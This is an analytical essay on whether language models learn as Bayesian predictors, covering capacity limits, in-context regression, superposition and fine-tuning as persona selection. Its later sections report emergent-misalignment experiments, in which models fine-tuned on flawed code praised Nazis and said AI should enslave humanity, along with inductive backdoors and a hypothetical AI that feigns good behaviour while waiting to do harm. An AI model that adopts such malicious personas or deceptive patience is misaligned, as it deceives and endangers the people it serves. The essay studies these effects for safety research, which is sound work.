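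This is good evidence that networks do not learn in proportion to the evidence, but it isn't yet evidence about SGD, because the theory describes the best possible learner with limited storage and leaves out the training method. *Exact Scaling Laws for a Random-Features Bigram Model* (2026) analyses a model that predicts each token from the one before it and is simple enough to solve exactly. It shows that limited capacity can produce regular improvements with model size, and presents this as a complement to explanations based on optimisation. Capacity and optimisation probably both mattered in the experiments by Gu and colleagues. The number of steps needed to learn the biographies grew at least exponentially as their share of the corpus fell, so the observed thresholds partly depend on how long the models were trained.

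An author's style or a character's habits differ from facts about people, and the closest Gu and colleagues came to testing them was with a skill. They added worked examples of finding the slope between two points to a collection of mathematical web pages, and accuracy showed the same kind of threshold. If styles behave similarly, a small model will write in a generic voice for all sufficiently rare authors, however long it trains.

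### Learning the family instead of its members

A network that can't learn ten thousand poets one by one can instead learn how poets tend to differ, then work out a particular poet's habits from the prompt. Raventós, Paul and colleagues studied this alternative in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (2023), using a setting where both strategies have exact formulas.

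Each task in their experiment is a list $w$ of eight hidden numbers. A prompt contains up to 16 examples, each with eight random inputs $x$ and a target $y = w \cdot x$ plus noise of variance $\sigma^2 = 0.25$. The network has to predict each target from its inputs and the earlier examples. Before training, the researchers drew a fixed set of $M$ tasks from a Gaussian distribution. Every training prompt used one of these tasks, with fresh inputs and noise.

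The predictor with the lowest possible training loss is the Bayesian whose prior contains those $M$ tasks and no others. It estimates $w$ by averaging over them, giving more weight to the tasks that fit the examples better:

$$\hat{w} = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{M} w_i \exp\big(-\tfrac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_j (y_j - w_i \cdot x_j)^2\big)}{\sum_{i=1}^{M} \exp\big(-\tfrac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_j (y_j - w_i \cdot x_j)^2\big)}.$$

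For a new task from the same Gaussian, the best predictor is *ridge regression*, a standard method that fits the examples while pulling the estimate toward zero:

$$\hat{w} = (X^\top X + \sigma^2 I)^{-1} X^\top y,$$

where the rows of $X$ are the inputs seen so far. Ridge regression is Bayesian too, but its prior is the whole Gaussian.

Suppose the input is a single number and the two training tasks are $y = x$ and $y = -x$. A prompt comes from a new task, $y = 0.5x$, and every example in it is $x = 1$, $y = 0.5$. After one example, the Bayesian predictor limited to the training tasks estimates the slope at 0.96, and ridge regression estimates it at 0.40. After 16 examples, the estimates are 1.00 and 0.49. The Bayesian predictor now assigns almost all its probability to the nearer training task, $y = x$, and more examples cannot bring its estimate to 0.5.

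Raventós and colleagues trained transformers with Adam on different numbers of tasks. With up to about 64 tasks, the networks matched the Bayesian predictor whose prior contains only the training tasks, and they did badly on new tasks. With more training tasks, they moved toward ridge regression and did much better on new tasks than that predictor, but their training loss was higher than it could have been.

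The researchers then increased the number of prompts per task. With task counts up to a threshold between $2^{14}$ and $2^{15}$ (roughly 16,000 to 33,000), this brought the network closer to the predictor with the lowest training loss, as one would expect for any number of tasks. Above the threshold, it brought the network closer to ridge regression. The threshold grew only about linearly with the number of inputs, roughly doubling from 8 inputs to 16 and again from 16 to 32, even though the space of possible tasks grows exponentially.

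At $2^{14}$ tasks, the standard run contained about 7,800 prompts per task, which is ample for working out each task's eight numbers. Storage also seems to have been sufficient. A network of that shape has roughly 1.6 million weights, which at 3.6 bits each could hold all 16,384 tasks with about 43 bits for every number. Comparing a prompt with thousands of tasks in one pass could have exceeded the available computation. But if either storage or computation had been the limit, widening the network should have moved the threshold, and it did not. Extra width or depth raised the threshold only in a much smaller network, whose threshold was between $2^{11}$ and $2^{12}$ tasks.

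Another possibility is that the network memorised the training tasks imprecisely. Raventós and colleagues tested this by comparing the transformer with a Bayesian predictor whose prior replaced each training task with a small Gaussian cloud, sized to give the best results on new tasks. The transformer still did better. They concluded that Bayesian inference over the training tasks could not explain the networks' behaviour, and suggested that an implicit bias in training favoured the more general solution. *Weight decay*, an explicit penalty on large weights, lowered the threshold further but made the predictions worse.

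Claim (c) in its strict form clearly fails here. The training tasks are the sources and each prompt comes from one of them, but the network's predictions are not the posterior predictive over them. This failure is useful, though, because people want language models to handle authors and tasks that were not in the corpus.

### Weighing loss against complexity

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, offer a Bayesian explanation for the switch. They call the Bayesian predictor whose prior covers only the training tasks the *memorising* predictor, and the one with the broader prior the *generalising* predictor. They trained transformers on linear regression, on estimating the mix of colours in an urn from a sequence of draws, and on classifying noisy items. In all three settings, the transformers moved between the two predictors. With intermediate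 numbers of tasks, the transformers generalised first and memorised later, so longer training made them worse at new tasks.

In their account, training is itself Bayesian inference, with the two predictors as the hypotheses. The posterior odds depend on how well each predictor fits the training data and on how complex it is:

$$\log \frac{P(\text{memorising})}{P(\text{generalising})} = \gamma N^{1-\alpha}\,\Delta L \;-\; \log 2\,\big(K_{\text{mem}}^{\beta} - K_{\text{gen}}^{\beta}\big).$$

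$\Delta L$ is how much lower the memorising predictor's average loss is on training tasks, and $N$ measures the amount of training. An ideal learner's evidence would grow in proportion to $N$. Wurgaft and colleagues use $N^{1-\alpha}$ because a network's loss typically falls as a power law, which they take to mean that the network does not fully use its data. $K$ is a predictor's complexity, estimated by compressing the code and data needed to run it. The memorising predictor's complexity grows with the number of tasks because it has to list them all.

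Early in training, $N$ is small and the simpler, generalising predictor has the advantage. The loss term grows with training, and the switch comes when it equals the complexity term. Suppose $\alpha = 0.5$, $\gamma\,\Delta L = 1$ and the complexity term is 100. The switch comes at $N = 100^2 = 10{,}000$. If extra tasks double the complexity term, the switch moves to $N = 40{,}000$. If they also halve $\Delta L$, because a longer list of tasks resembles the full Gaussian more closely, it moves to $N = 160{,}000$. With enough tasks, the switch would not happen within any practical training run.

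The network's predictions should be an average of the two predictors, weighted by these posterior probabilities. To test this, Wurgaft and colleagues fitted the constants $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ on some combinations of training length and number of tasks, then predicted the others. They repeated this for 72 configurations, each with 11 training runs:

| Setting | Match with the network's predictions | Correlation between the posterior and the network's position between the two predictors |
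|---|---|---|
| Urns | rank correlation 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Linear regression | $R^2$ of 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Classification | agreement 0.92 | 0.98 |

The formula also correctly predicted that the time before memorising takes over grows faster than the number of tasks.

This account challenges the threshold that Raventós and colleagues found. Wurgaft and colleagues found that networks trained on 256 or 512 regression tasks generalised until training stopped, but were approaching the memorising predictor faster than the generalising one. They infer that the networks would eventually memorise for every number of tasks they examined. Raventós and colleagues had trained their small network for four times as long without seeing the threshold move, so the disagreement is about training runs longer than either group has tried.

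### Does this rescue the Bayesian reading?

We learn little from calling a predictor Bayesian unless something limits the choice of prior. Even the one-weight model that gives x a probability of 0.26 after any history is an ideal Bayesian if its prior assigns probability 1 to every token being an independent draw with that probability of x. Raventós and colleagues called the generalising solution non-Bayesian because they took the training tasks as the prior. Wurgaft and colleagues reply that the question is under what assumptions in-context learning is Bayesian, and they cautiously conclude that it is approximately Bayesian.

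Their prior helps predict what the network does rather than just relabelling it. They estimated complexity with ordinary compression software, and three fitted constants accounted for the results of many runs, including some left out of the fit. But two of those constants, $\alpha$ and $\beta$, correct Bayes' rule with a standard simplicity prior. Without $\alpha$, the formula predicts memorising much too early, and without $\beta$, it penalises complexity far too heavily. The first correction makes this a tempered posterior whose temperature rises as training continues. The second depends on the network, since the fitted $\beta$ fell exponentially as the layers got wider, so the "prior" partly measures capacity. In three of the classification configurations, the researchers also had to multiply the size of the generalising program by five to get a good fit.

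The training schedule also matters, although a posterior has no term for it. At a constant learning rate, the networks stopped short of the full memorisation that the formula predicts. Lowering the rate during training brought them closer to the prediction, but not reliably. In one regression setup, lowering the rate worked when the researchers had first raised it to its full value over 500 steps, but failed when they had raised it over 5,000.

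The probabilities in the account by Wurgaft and colleagues also mean something different from those in claim (b). If the posterior probability of memorising is 0.7, (b) predicts that about 70% of training runs produce a network that memorises and the rest produce one that generalises. In the account by Wurgaft and colleagues, every run produces a network whose predictions are a 70:30 blend of the two. Comparing runs with many random seeds near the switch would distinguish these predictions. If the runs all produced similar blends, that would count against (b) in this setting.

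This leaves a weaker claim than (c), that a network's prior over contexts depends not only on each source's share of the corpus but also on how hard the sources are to describe, how large the network is and how long it trained. Wurgaft and colleagues note that other researchers reached a similar trade-off from singular learning theory, with a measure of complexity related to the learning coefficient. That makes the trade-off more credible, but it doesn't show that SGD is responsible, because any training method that finds simple solutions first would produce much the same pattern. The experiments also had only two serious candidate solutions, whereas a language model has a vast number of partial solutions between memorising individual authors and learning how authors vary.

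### Contexts that share weights

A language model uses the same weights for all contexts, whereas the budget for A, B and C counts each context separately. Sharing weights lets the model store more, but it also lets contexts interfere with each other.

*Superposition* means that a network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. For example, the toy network of Chen and colleagues represented six inputs with two numbers. The six inputs can be drawn as arrows in a plane, 60 degrees apart, each of length $\sqrt{2}$. If one input is on, with a value of 1, its own output receives 2, its two neighbours receive 1 each, and the others receive negative values. Subtracting 1 from every output and setting negative results to zero leaves only the correct output, with a value of 1, so two numbers are enough to recover the input without error.

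This works because only one input is on at a time. If the first and third inputs are on together, each receives $2 - 1 = 1$, which the subtraction reduces to zero. The second input, which is off, receives 1 from each side and ends up with a value of 1. The network's output then shows only the second input as on and misses the two that were, an error called *interference*.

Interference is milder in higher dimensions. Two random directions in a space of 1,000 dimensions typically overlap by about 3%. With ten other features active, the combined disturbance is about 10% of the signal, and with a thousand it is as large as the signal. A network can therefore store far more features than it has dimensions if few of them are active at once. This works well for contexts, because most texts have one genre and a few voices. The features for maritime contracts and those for teenage diaries could overlap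 heavily and rarely cause an error. A prompt that combined the two could produce errors that neither causes alone, and training would do little to correct them because it hardly ever includes such texts. A Bayesian with separate hypotheses for the two sources would not have this interference.

Contexts also share information. Suppose that 10 million of the 30 million bits for context B describe English grammar, which is also required for context A. A and B then take 70 million bits together, and the network with room for 80 million can fit C after all. The more a context has in common with the rest of the corpus, the rarer it can be before the network drops it. Gu and colleagues assumed for simplicity that their two kinds of text had no information in common, which is reasonable for random birth dates. It is much less reasonable for authors, who share a language, genres and a world to write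 about. A rare author who resembles common ones should therefore be easier to learn than the formula suggests.

Sharing can affect whole strategies too. *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (2025) describes a task that a transformer could solve either from its weights or from the prompt. Pure in-context learning appeared and then faded, and the network eventually settled on a mixture of the two strategies. The paper proposes that the strategies compete but also make each other easier to learn, so the one that finally dominates can be why the other appeared at all. If that is common, a formula that scores each solution separately by its loss and complexity will miss some of what training does, because how easily the network learns one solution depends on which others it has already begun to learn.

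## 2024 to 2026: fine-tuning read as an update over contexts

After a model has learned to predict its corpus, developers usually fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller, narrower dataset. This turns a model that can continue any text into an assistant that answers questions. Some supporters of the conjecture regard fine-tuning as a continuation of the same Bayesian learning. In their view, the corpus gives the model a prior over the people and processes that write text, fine-tuning shifts that prior, and the prompt shifts it again. If they are right, one could predict what a model will learn from a small, unusual dataset by asking what sort of author would have produced it.

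### The argument on LessWrong

RogerDearnaley made this case in early 2026, in the same two-part essay where he calls the conjecture about SGD unproven. He is evidently Roger Dearnaley, because he quotes *Interpreting the Learning of Deceit* (2023) as his own work, and that post gives his full name.

The essay builds on *Simulators*, which distinguishes the model from the characters in its text. A *base model*, trained only on the corpus, gives any behaviour the probability

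$$P(\text{behaviour} \mid \text{corpus}, \text{prompt}),$$

and a fine-tuned model gives it the probability

$$P(\text{behaviour} \mid \text{corpus}, \text{fine-tuning data}, \text{prompt}).$$

Dearnaley reads the items after the conditioning bar as a series of Bayesian updates in chronological order. He is less sure that this reading applies to reinforcement learning, and he expects it to fail for behaviour that is too rare in the corpus or too hard for the network.

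The first formula expresses claim (c), that a fixed model uses its prompt as a Bayesian would. Dearnaley said in a forum comment that learning theory proves the link between corpus shares and the model's prior, because SGD approximates Bayesian learning. The link can be proved with enough data and capacity, but the proof relies only on the loss, not on SGD approximating Bayesian learning.

The second formula requires more than (c) provides. In (c), every document has its own latent context, and the prior probability of each source is the share of the corpus it wrote. Suppose a corpus has a million conversations with an assistant, and in 1,000 of them the assistant talks like a Victorian. If the learner only added 200 more Victorian conversations to the corpus, their share would rise from 0.10% to 0.12%. A Bayesian who reasoned this way would still expect the next conversation to be modern.

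Fine-tuning often changes models far more than that. Bayes' rule produces a large change only if the learner assumes that one unknown speaker is behind every conversation, including future ones. Two replies that a Victorian would each be 100 times as likely to give then turn odds of about 1,000 to 1 against a Victorian into 10 to 1 in favour. The proof of (c) gives no reason to expect this assumption, which adds a latent variable shared by all conversations. Dearnaley instead attributes the large change to an error in how SGD approximates Bayesian updating. He says that because fine-tuning shows the network only one kind of example, the network changes as if it had seen far more of those examples than it has.

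### When a context counts as a persona

In a forum reply, Dearnaley proposed defining personas mathematically as the "meaningfully distinct (i.e. perplexity-reducing) token-generation contexts" found in the training data. Perplexity measures prediction error based on the log-loss, so a context counts if knowing it improves the predictions. In the two-author corpus from the first section, knowing the author lowers the best possible loss on the first token from 0.83 to 0.72 bits. Splitting author A into two identical authors doesn't lower the loss any further, so it adds no persona.

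A Wikipedia article is a persona by this definition, even though many people edit it. Dearnaley later narrowed the term to contexts that resemble a human or an agent, because applying it to the output of an automatic weather station seemed odd.

Another participant liked the definition but warned that a latent variable that identifies how a document came about need not be a trait that shapes goals, beliefs or behaviour. For example, if a book was scanned badly, knowing about the scanner helps to predict misread letters. That makes the scan a meaningfully distinct context, but it has no bearing on what the author wanted.

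The difference matters for fine-tuning because one dataset can be evidence about several latent variables at once. A list of obsolete bird names might mean that the speaker lives in the nineteenth century, or that the text comes from an index of old books. Only the first would change answers about politics and technology. Both are contexts under the definition, which gives no reason to expect one more than the other.

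### Anthropic's version

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) give a narrower account in *The Persona Selection Model*. They work at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and they don't claim the idea is original. They focus mainly on one character, the Assistant, whose lines the model writes when a user talks to it.

According to *The persona selection model*, the corpus teaches a distribution over personas, which contains many hypotheses about what the Assistant is like. Each training episode consists of an input $x$ and a reply $y$. An episode raises the probability of the personas that would have given that reply and lowers the probability of those that would not. Written out, this is

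$$P(\text{persona} \mid \text{episodes}) \propto P(\text{persona}) \prod_i P(y_i \mid x_i, \text{persona}).$$

The product runs over all the episodes, so the formula includes a speaker shared across them, which (c) lacks. The result is still a distribution, and the prompt can shift it further. For instance, a long prompt full of examples in which the Assistant obeys harmful requests is strong evidence that this Assistant obeys them.

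Dearnaley ties his account to the conjecture about SGD, but Marks and colleagues say only that one can view later training as such an update. They allow that a model may learn new skills in later training, such as the syntax for calling a software tool, and they leave open whether the Assistant's traits explain everything the model does. Their version could therefore be useful even if (a) and (b) were false.

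### An unnamed city, faulty code and old birds

The evidence comes mostly from experiments in which a model learned more from a narrow dataset than the dataset contained.

Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, fine-tuned a model on distances between named cities and a place called "City 50337", using the real distances to Paris. When the researchers asked about City 50337, the model answered that it was Paris, that it was in France and that people there spoke French. One distance places a city on a circle, a second usually leaves two possible points, and a third usually leaves one. No single example identified Paris, so training must have combined them.

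The model could have fitted the data equally well with a table of distances for a city with no other properties, so it did not need to identify the city as Paris. But Dearnaley says that almost any view of language models would predict this result. Any learner that reuses what it already knows about Paris, instead of building a new entry, would behave this way.

Earlier work on fine-tuning with statements of fact was less encouraging. The researchers reported that such statements influenced Llama-2 slightly more than GPT-3, though the two models had similar abilities. When the training data also confirmed some of the statements, a Bayesian learner should have trusted the untested ones noticeably more, but the effect was smaller than expected. One researcher added that he did not know how to define the correct Bayesian answer, since it might depend on the whole pretraining corpus.

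The second experiment, which made the subject famous, came in February 2025, when Betley, Tan, Evans and others fine-tuned an assistant on requests for short pieces of code. Each training reply did what the user asked but also contained a security flaw that nobody had requested or mentioned. The resulting model sometimes gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, such as praising Nazi leaders or declaring that AI should enslave humanity. Depending on the question, about 5% to 40% of its answers were malicious. The researchers called the effect *emergent misalignment*.

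They also found the effect in a base model with no assistant training. Training on lists of numbers with sinister associations, such as 666, produced a similar effect. The effect largely disappeared when the training prompts gave a legitimate reason for wanting flawed code. In *Emergent Misalignment*, a talk on the work, Evans (2025) added that the effect was stronger in GPT-4.1, a newer model.

Dearnaley asks who would keep slipping security flaws into other people's code. His candidates include a spy protecting his cover, a security lecturer's assistant preparing exercises, and an internet troll who does it for fun. The spy and the assistant would mostly behave well elsewhere, but the troll would be unpleasant everywhere. More examples of flawed code don't help distinguish these candidates, so the model should end up with a mixture of them and be malicious only part of the time. He estimates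 the troll's share at no more than about 20%, which is within the observed range, although he chose the number after seeing the results.

Mathew Khoriaty tested the same inference without fine-tuning, in an informal experiment that Dearnaley describes. He gave a Llama base model with 405 billion weights a forum thread in which one user kept posting flawed code. The comments the model then generated for that user were sexist 21% of the time, compared with 7% when the code was correct. Comments from another user in the thread, who had posted no code, were sexist 16% of the time, though this increase was not quite statistically significant. Much of the inference may therefore have been about the context, in this case the kind of forum, rather than about a persona.

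The third experiment used a harmless dataset. In *Weird Generalization & Inductive Backdoors* (December 2025), Betley, Cocola and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 208 examples in which a user asked for a bird species and the assistant gave an obsolete nineteenth-century name. Afterwards the model often answered unrelated questions as if it were the nineteenth century. It named the electrical telegraph as a major recent invention and gave the number of US states as 38.

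These answers do not come from one consistent speaker. The country had 38 states from 1876 to 1889, when the telegraph was decades old. The bird names came from Audubon's *The Birds of America*, finished in 1838, when there were 26 states. The model also sometimes expressed modern views in period language, or period views in modern language, whereas a single latent speaker's opinions and prose should change together. The experimenters therefore define a nineteenth-century persona as a set of behaviours and characters with only the century in common. That definition is reasonable, but it weakens the picture of a model choosing among complete people.

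### Narrow and broad explanations

Betley and colleagues explain the bird result with three hypotheses. The first is that the assistant is modern, but a modern assistant would almost never give only obsolete names. The second is that it belongs to the nineteenth century, and the third is that it does so only when someone asks about birds. The last two give the training data exactly the same probability, so any preference between them must come from the prior.

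The flawed code raises the same problem. Call the explanation "this assistant writes flawed code" narrow and "this assistant wants to harm people" broad, and suppose the narrow one starts ahead by 9 to 1. If both predict the training data $D$ equally well, then

$$\frac{P(\text{narrow} \mid D)}{P(\text{broad} \mid D)} = \frac{P(D \mid \text{narrow})}{P(D \mid \text{broad})} \cdot \frac{P(\text{narrow})}{P(\text{broad})} = 1 \times 9.$$

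A million more examples of flawed code would leave the odds at 9 to 1 against the broad explanation. Answers to questions about other things are far more useful evidence. Five ordinary, decent answers, each half as likely under the broad explanation, would multiply the odds by $2^5 = 32$, to 288 to 1, and lower the probability of the broad explanation from 10% to about 0.35%. If the broad explanation had started ahead by 9 to 1, the same five answers would have lowered its probability from 90% to about 22%.

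Evans proposes that emergent misalignment occurs because training rewards malicious behaviour on code, while nothing in the dataset pushes the model to stay decent on other subjects. His hypothesis fits this arithmetic but does not depend on Bayes' rule. If nothing opposes a change, it can spread in any learner whose knowledge of one subject affects its answers on another.

SGD need not respect the tie, either. Consider a toy model whose predictions are an explicit mixture of explanations, with weights $\pi_i = e^{a_i}/\sum_j e^{a_j}$. When an example $y$ arrives, Bayes' rule adds $\log p_i(y)$ to each score $a_i$. A gradient step on the log-loss instead adds

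$$\epsilon\,(r_i - \pi_i), \qquad r_i = \frac{\pi_i\,p_i(y)}{\sum_j \pi_j\,p_j(y)},$$

where $r_i$ is the posterior probability of explanation $i$ after that one example.

Suppose the mixture starts with 90% on a helpful assistant, 9% on the narrow explanation and 1% on the broad one. The flawed code is impossible under the helpful assistant and equally likely under the other two. A Bayesian moves to 90% narrow and 10% broad after one example and stays there. The first gradient step raises the narrow score by $0.81\epsilon$ and the broad score by $0.09\epsilon$. With small steps, the odds of narrow against broad rise from 9:1 to about 240:1 by the time the helpful assistant is down to 1%, even though the examples fit both explanations equally well.

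In this toy model, gradient descent strengthens whichever of two tied explanations is already ahead. Real networks do not keep a separate score for each explanation, so the numbers mean little for GPT-4.1, but the fine-tuning results are interesting because they involve such ties. One reader of the bird experiment suggested a similar mechanism, in which a pretrained network already contains circuits for talking like a person from the nineteenth century, and strengthening them is an easy way to lower the loss, whatever else they affect.

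The researchers also departed from Bayesian updating by training on the 208 examples three times. A Bayesian counts each example once. Counting it three times cubes the likelihood, which produces a cold tempered posterior. Cubing the likelihood doesn't change the relative odds of two explanations that predict the data equally well, but if one predicts the data slightly better, it exaggerates that advantage.

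### The solution that is easier for the network

If the fine-tuning data do not favour the broad explanation, something else must lead the model to it. Dearnaley points to the pretraining corpus, which contains text by many trolls and by hardly anyone who is malicious only about code. Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, instead measured properties of the network's solutions. They fine-tuned models on different harmful datasets and found that these led to the same direction in the models' activations, which represented general misalignment. Steering along that direction could control the misaligned behaviour.

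Soligo and colleagues also found a direction for narrow misalignment. Ordinary fine-tuning did not produce it, but training did once they added a loss based on the KL divergence, which penalises a model for moving its predictions away from those of a reference model. In the worked example, such a penalty on other subjects would have the same effect as the five decent answers. Compared with the narrow solution, the general one reached a lower loss, withstood perturbations better and had more influence on the model's predictions for pretraining text.

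The broad solution's lower loss conflicts with the assumption that both solutions fit the data equally well. If the broad solution gives each example a probability 1% higher, it overcomes prior odds of 9 to 1 against it after 221 examples. But the narrow explanation, taken as a hypothesis about the speaker, predicts the training data well by definition. Facts about trolls therefore can't produce the measured gap on their own, and it must come from how well a network can implement each solution with a limited change to its weights.

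Efficiency can still enter Bayes' rule as a prior over weights. Betley and colleagues cite earlier work in which narrow solutions needed larger weights to fit the data equally well. Suppose the prior is a Gaussian centred on the original weights, so the penalty grows with the square of the change. If the broad solution has a penalty of 4 nats and the narrow one needs a change 1.5 times as large, the narrow one has a penalty of 9 nats. The prior odds for the broad solution are then $e^5$, or about 148 to 1. Stability can enter in a similar way, because a solution that tolerates perturbations tends to occupy more volume in weight space, which is what matters in claim (b).

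The results of Soligo and colleagues are compatible with some Bayesian account of training, but they are some evidence against the version in which the prior is just the share of the corpus that each kind of speaker wrote. That version is hard to distinguish from one in which the prior favours speakers the network can represent easily, because common kinds of speaker are probably also easy to represent. An experiment could separate the two by training on an artificial corpus in which some traits are rare but simple and others are common but complicated, then fine-tuning on data that fits both kinds of trait equally well. If the model adopted the common trait regardless of its complexity, that would favour Dearnaley's account.

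Interpretability work supports a claim that both accounts share, that fine-tuning strengthens something the model already had. Marks and colleagues describe a 2025 study by Wang and others at OpenAI, who found a "toxic persona" feature in GPT-4o. The feature became more active after fine-tuning on misaligned data, and steering with it increased or reduced the misbehaviour. It was also active on quotations from morally questionable characters in pretraining text, which suggests the model had it before fine-tuning. Marks and colleagues caution that features reused from pretraining may simply be easier for researchers to interpret than new ones.

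### How sturdy the effect is

Soligo and colleagues call emergent misalignment robust, and built datasets that induce it more consistently than the flawed code did. Earlier work by much of the same team had reached misalignment rates of around 40%, with mostly coherent answers, by training on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless suggestions about extreme sports. The original models had been less coherent and often answered unrelated questions with code. A critic on LessWrong objected that the newer tests also ask open-ended questions that invite advice. Bad medical advice is closer to bad financial advice than code is to Nazism, so the higher rates may reflect an easier test.

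*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports a less stable phenomenon. Narrow fine-tuning induced misalignment, but the results depended heavily on seemingly minor properties of the training data. At first, a few well-behaved examples seemed to realign the model almost at once, much as five decent answers do in the worked example. This effect depended largely on a difference in response length. After the researchers evened out the lengths while keeping the meaning, further training could repeatedly switch the models between misaligned and aligned behaviour.

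A general Bayesian account could accommodate this, since length is evidence too. If the bad answers are short and the good ones long, "bad when brief" is another narrow explanation that fits the data. The result is much harder to explain if the latent variables are supposed to be characters, because a troll's character should not improve when his answers get longer. The same paper reports only limited evidence of stable internal signatures of misalignment, which is at odds with the single shared direction that Soligo and colleagues describe. Both findings could be right if the two groups used sufficiently different data.

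### Prediction or hindsight

Soligo and colleagues report that experts in a pre-registered survey failed to predict emergent misalignment. If the persona account makes the result obvious, the experts either did not use that account or could not derive the prediction from it.

Dearnaley replies that he had published the essential idea more than a year earlier. *Interpreting the Learning of Deceit* warned that a base model already knows every manipulative trick humans use, and that reinforcement learning would bring out any trick that earned a higher score. It named psychopaths as a source of such behaviour, and he now adds that no psychopath is malicious on only one subject. The warning deserves some credit as a prediction, but it was about training that rewards deceit. Nobody could have predicted from it that training on flawed code leads a model to praise Nazis, or how often. Dearnaley also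 concedes that nobody guided by the theory ran the experiment first, although they could have done so at least a year sooner.

Dearnaley offers a finer test, in which different datasets should produce different mixtures of speakers. Consistent security flaws suggest malice, while bad advice could just as easily come from an overconfident fool. The OpenAI study found such a difference. Models trained on bad advice made up facts in 98% to 100% of the relevant tests, while the model trained on flawed code rarely did. But a model trained to state falsehoods could learn to state more of them without giving more weight to a foolish speaker, and Dearnaley published his analysis after the study appeared.

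Betley and colleagues are more careful. They call their Bayesian account of the bird names post hoc and say that explaining a generalisation afterwards is different from predicting how a model will generalise from a new dataset.

Another problem with the persona selection model is that its defenders can attribute awkward results to poor simulation. When asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 worked out that it was, answered that it was not, then apologised and corrected itself. No ordinary human character talks like that. Marks and colleagues suggest that the network failed to combine conflicting beliefs about the Assistant. They may well be right, but if any strange behaviour can be explained as poor simulation, it can hardly count as evidence against the model.

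A proper prediction would put numbers into Bayes' rule before fine-tuning starts. One could prompt the original model to speak as a troll, a lecturer's assistant or a spy, and use the probability it gives to the dataset in each role as the likelihood. The original model's unprompted behaviour would provide a rough prior. The product of prior and likelihood should then predict how often the fine-tuned model takes on each role, on questions chosen in advance. Betley and colleagues point to existing methods that predict emergent misalignment from a dataset without fine-tuning on it, though they doubt that a general predictive theory will be easy to find.

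### Prompts that explain a bad trait away

If a training example changes the model by serving as evidence about the speaker, changing what the example is evidence of should change the result. *Inoculation prompting*, which Wichers and colleagues and Tan and colleagues introduced separately in 2025, does this by altering the training prompts so that the user explicitly asks for the flawed code in the replies. Marks and colleagues report that a model trained this way does not become broadly misaligned.

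Suppose a helpful assistant starts out 99 times as likely as a malicious one, and the malicious one is 90 times as likely to produce a flaw the user didn't request. After two examples of such flaws, the malicious assistant is about 82 times as likely as the helpful one. If the user asked for the flaw, both assistants would supply it, so each example has a likelihood ratio of about 1 and the odds stay at 99 to 1 in favour of the helpful assistant, however long training continues.

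This is the most persuasive result for the persona account because it comes from an intervention in which the replies are the same in both conditions. But the new prompt also changes two other things.

One is how much the model learns. If a model already gives the flawed reply a probability of 0.95 when someone asks for it, training has little left to correct. For a single yes-or-no output under log-loss, the gradient is proportional to one minus the probability of the reply being trained. That factor is 0.05 with the request, and 0.99 without it if the model then gives the reply a probability of 0.01. The request therefore makes the gradient about twenty times smaller, and every side effect of training should shrink too, whether or not a persona is involved.

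The other is the match between training and testing. The researchers want the model to behave well when the special prompt is absent, so they test it without the prompt. A model that had learned to be malicious whenever the prompt appears would pass that test. Adding the prompt to unrelated questions would help expose it. Another control is to train with a distinctive but irrelevant sentence in place of the request. If that sentence protects the model just as well, the protection comes from the sentence acting as a switch, not from its meaning. Ruling out weaker learning would also require comparing models whose weights had changed by similar amounts.

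Inoculation is also limited in practice because, as Betley and colleagues point out, the developer has to know which trait to explain away. Someone who trained a model on old bird names without foreseeing the Victorian opinions would have no reason to write an inoculation prompt for them.

### The share of well-behaved AI characters

If a model's prior over assistants comes from the characters it has read about, researchers should be able to change how the finished assistant behaves by changing how often well-behaved AI systems appear in the corpus. Descriptions of an assistant's behavior might be enough, without example dialogues. Berglund and colleagues (2023) trained a model on statements that an assistant called Pangolin answers in German. When they later told the model to respond as Pangolin, it answered in German.

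Marks and colleagues cite a direct test by Tice and colleagues (2026). The assistant behaved worse when pretraining gave more weight to descriptions of AI systems behaving badly, and better when it gave more weight to descriptions of good behaviour. The later training that turns a base model into an assistant did not erase this effect.

If only the shares matter, adding good characters can be easier than removing bad ones. Suppose a corpus has 1,000 texts about AI systems, and the system behaves badly in 950 of them. Making the two kinds equally common requires either writing 900 new texts with good behaviour or finding and deleting 900 of the 950 bad ones.

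The direction of the result is weak evidence for Bayesian learning, since any method that imitates its corpus would produce it. The size of the effect would be more informative. Under Bayes' rule, doubling the number of texts with good behaviour doubles the prior odds of a good character. Odds of 1 to 19, for example, would become 2 to 19, raising the probability from 5% to about 9.5%. A network with limited storage might instead show almost no change and then a jump, as Gu and colleagues' models did with biographies. Bayes' rule also predicts that two base models that differ fourfold in these odds will still differ fourfold after identical fine-tuning, provided that each kind of character predicts the fine-tuning data equally well in both models. Measuring behaviour before and after fine-tuning could test this.

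A participant in a LessWrong discussion of this approach raised a difficulty that follows from Bayes' rule. A well-behaved character and one that only pretends to be well behaved while waiting for a chance to do harm may produce exactly the same text. If one starts out three times as likely as the other, and both make the same predictions about all the data, it remains three times as likely afterwards.

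The proposed answer was to write stories in which the AI system has real opportunities to do harm over many years and never takes them. If a pretender would commit a betrayal in 1% of such stories, 300 stories without one reduce its odds by a factor of about 20. This works only against pretenders that would sometimes act in situations writers can describe. Adding more stories doesn't change the odds of a pretender that waits for something that never appears in the corpus.

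## 2017 to 2026: order of training, forgetting and reward

Fine-tuning comes after pretraining, and for a Bayesian the timing should make no difference. If the examples are independent once the hypothesis is fixed, the posterior after two of them is proportional to

$$P(h)\,P(x_1 \mid h)\,P(x_2 \mid h),$$

and the product is the same in either order. A Bayesian who studies the fine-tuning data first and the corpus second ends up with the same beliefs as one who studies them in the usual order, or shuffled together. This gives a simple test for any learner: train it on the same examples in two different orders and compare the results.

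### One parameter, two orders

SGD can fail this test with a single parameter. Let $p$ be a model's probability that the next token is x, and train $p$ directly on the squared error $\tfrac{1}{2}(p-y)^2$, where $y$ is 1 for an x and 0 for any other token. Each step is then

$$p_{\text{new}} = p + \epsilon\,(y - p).$$

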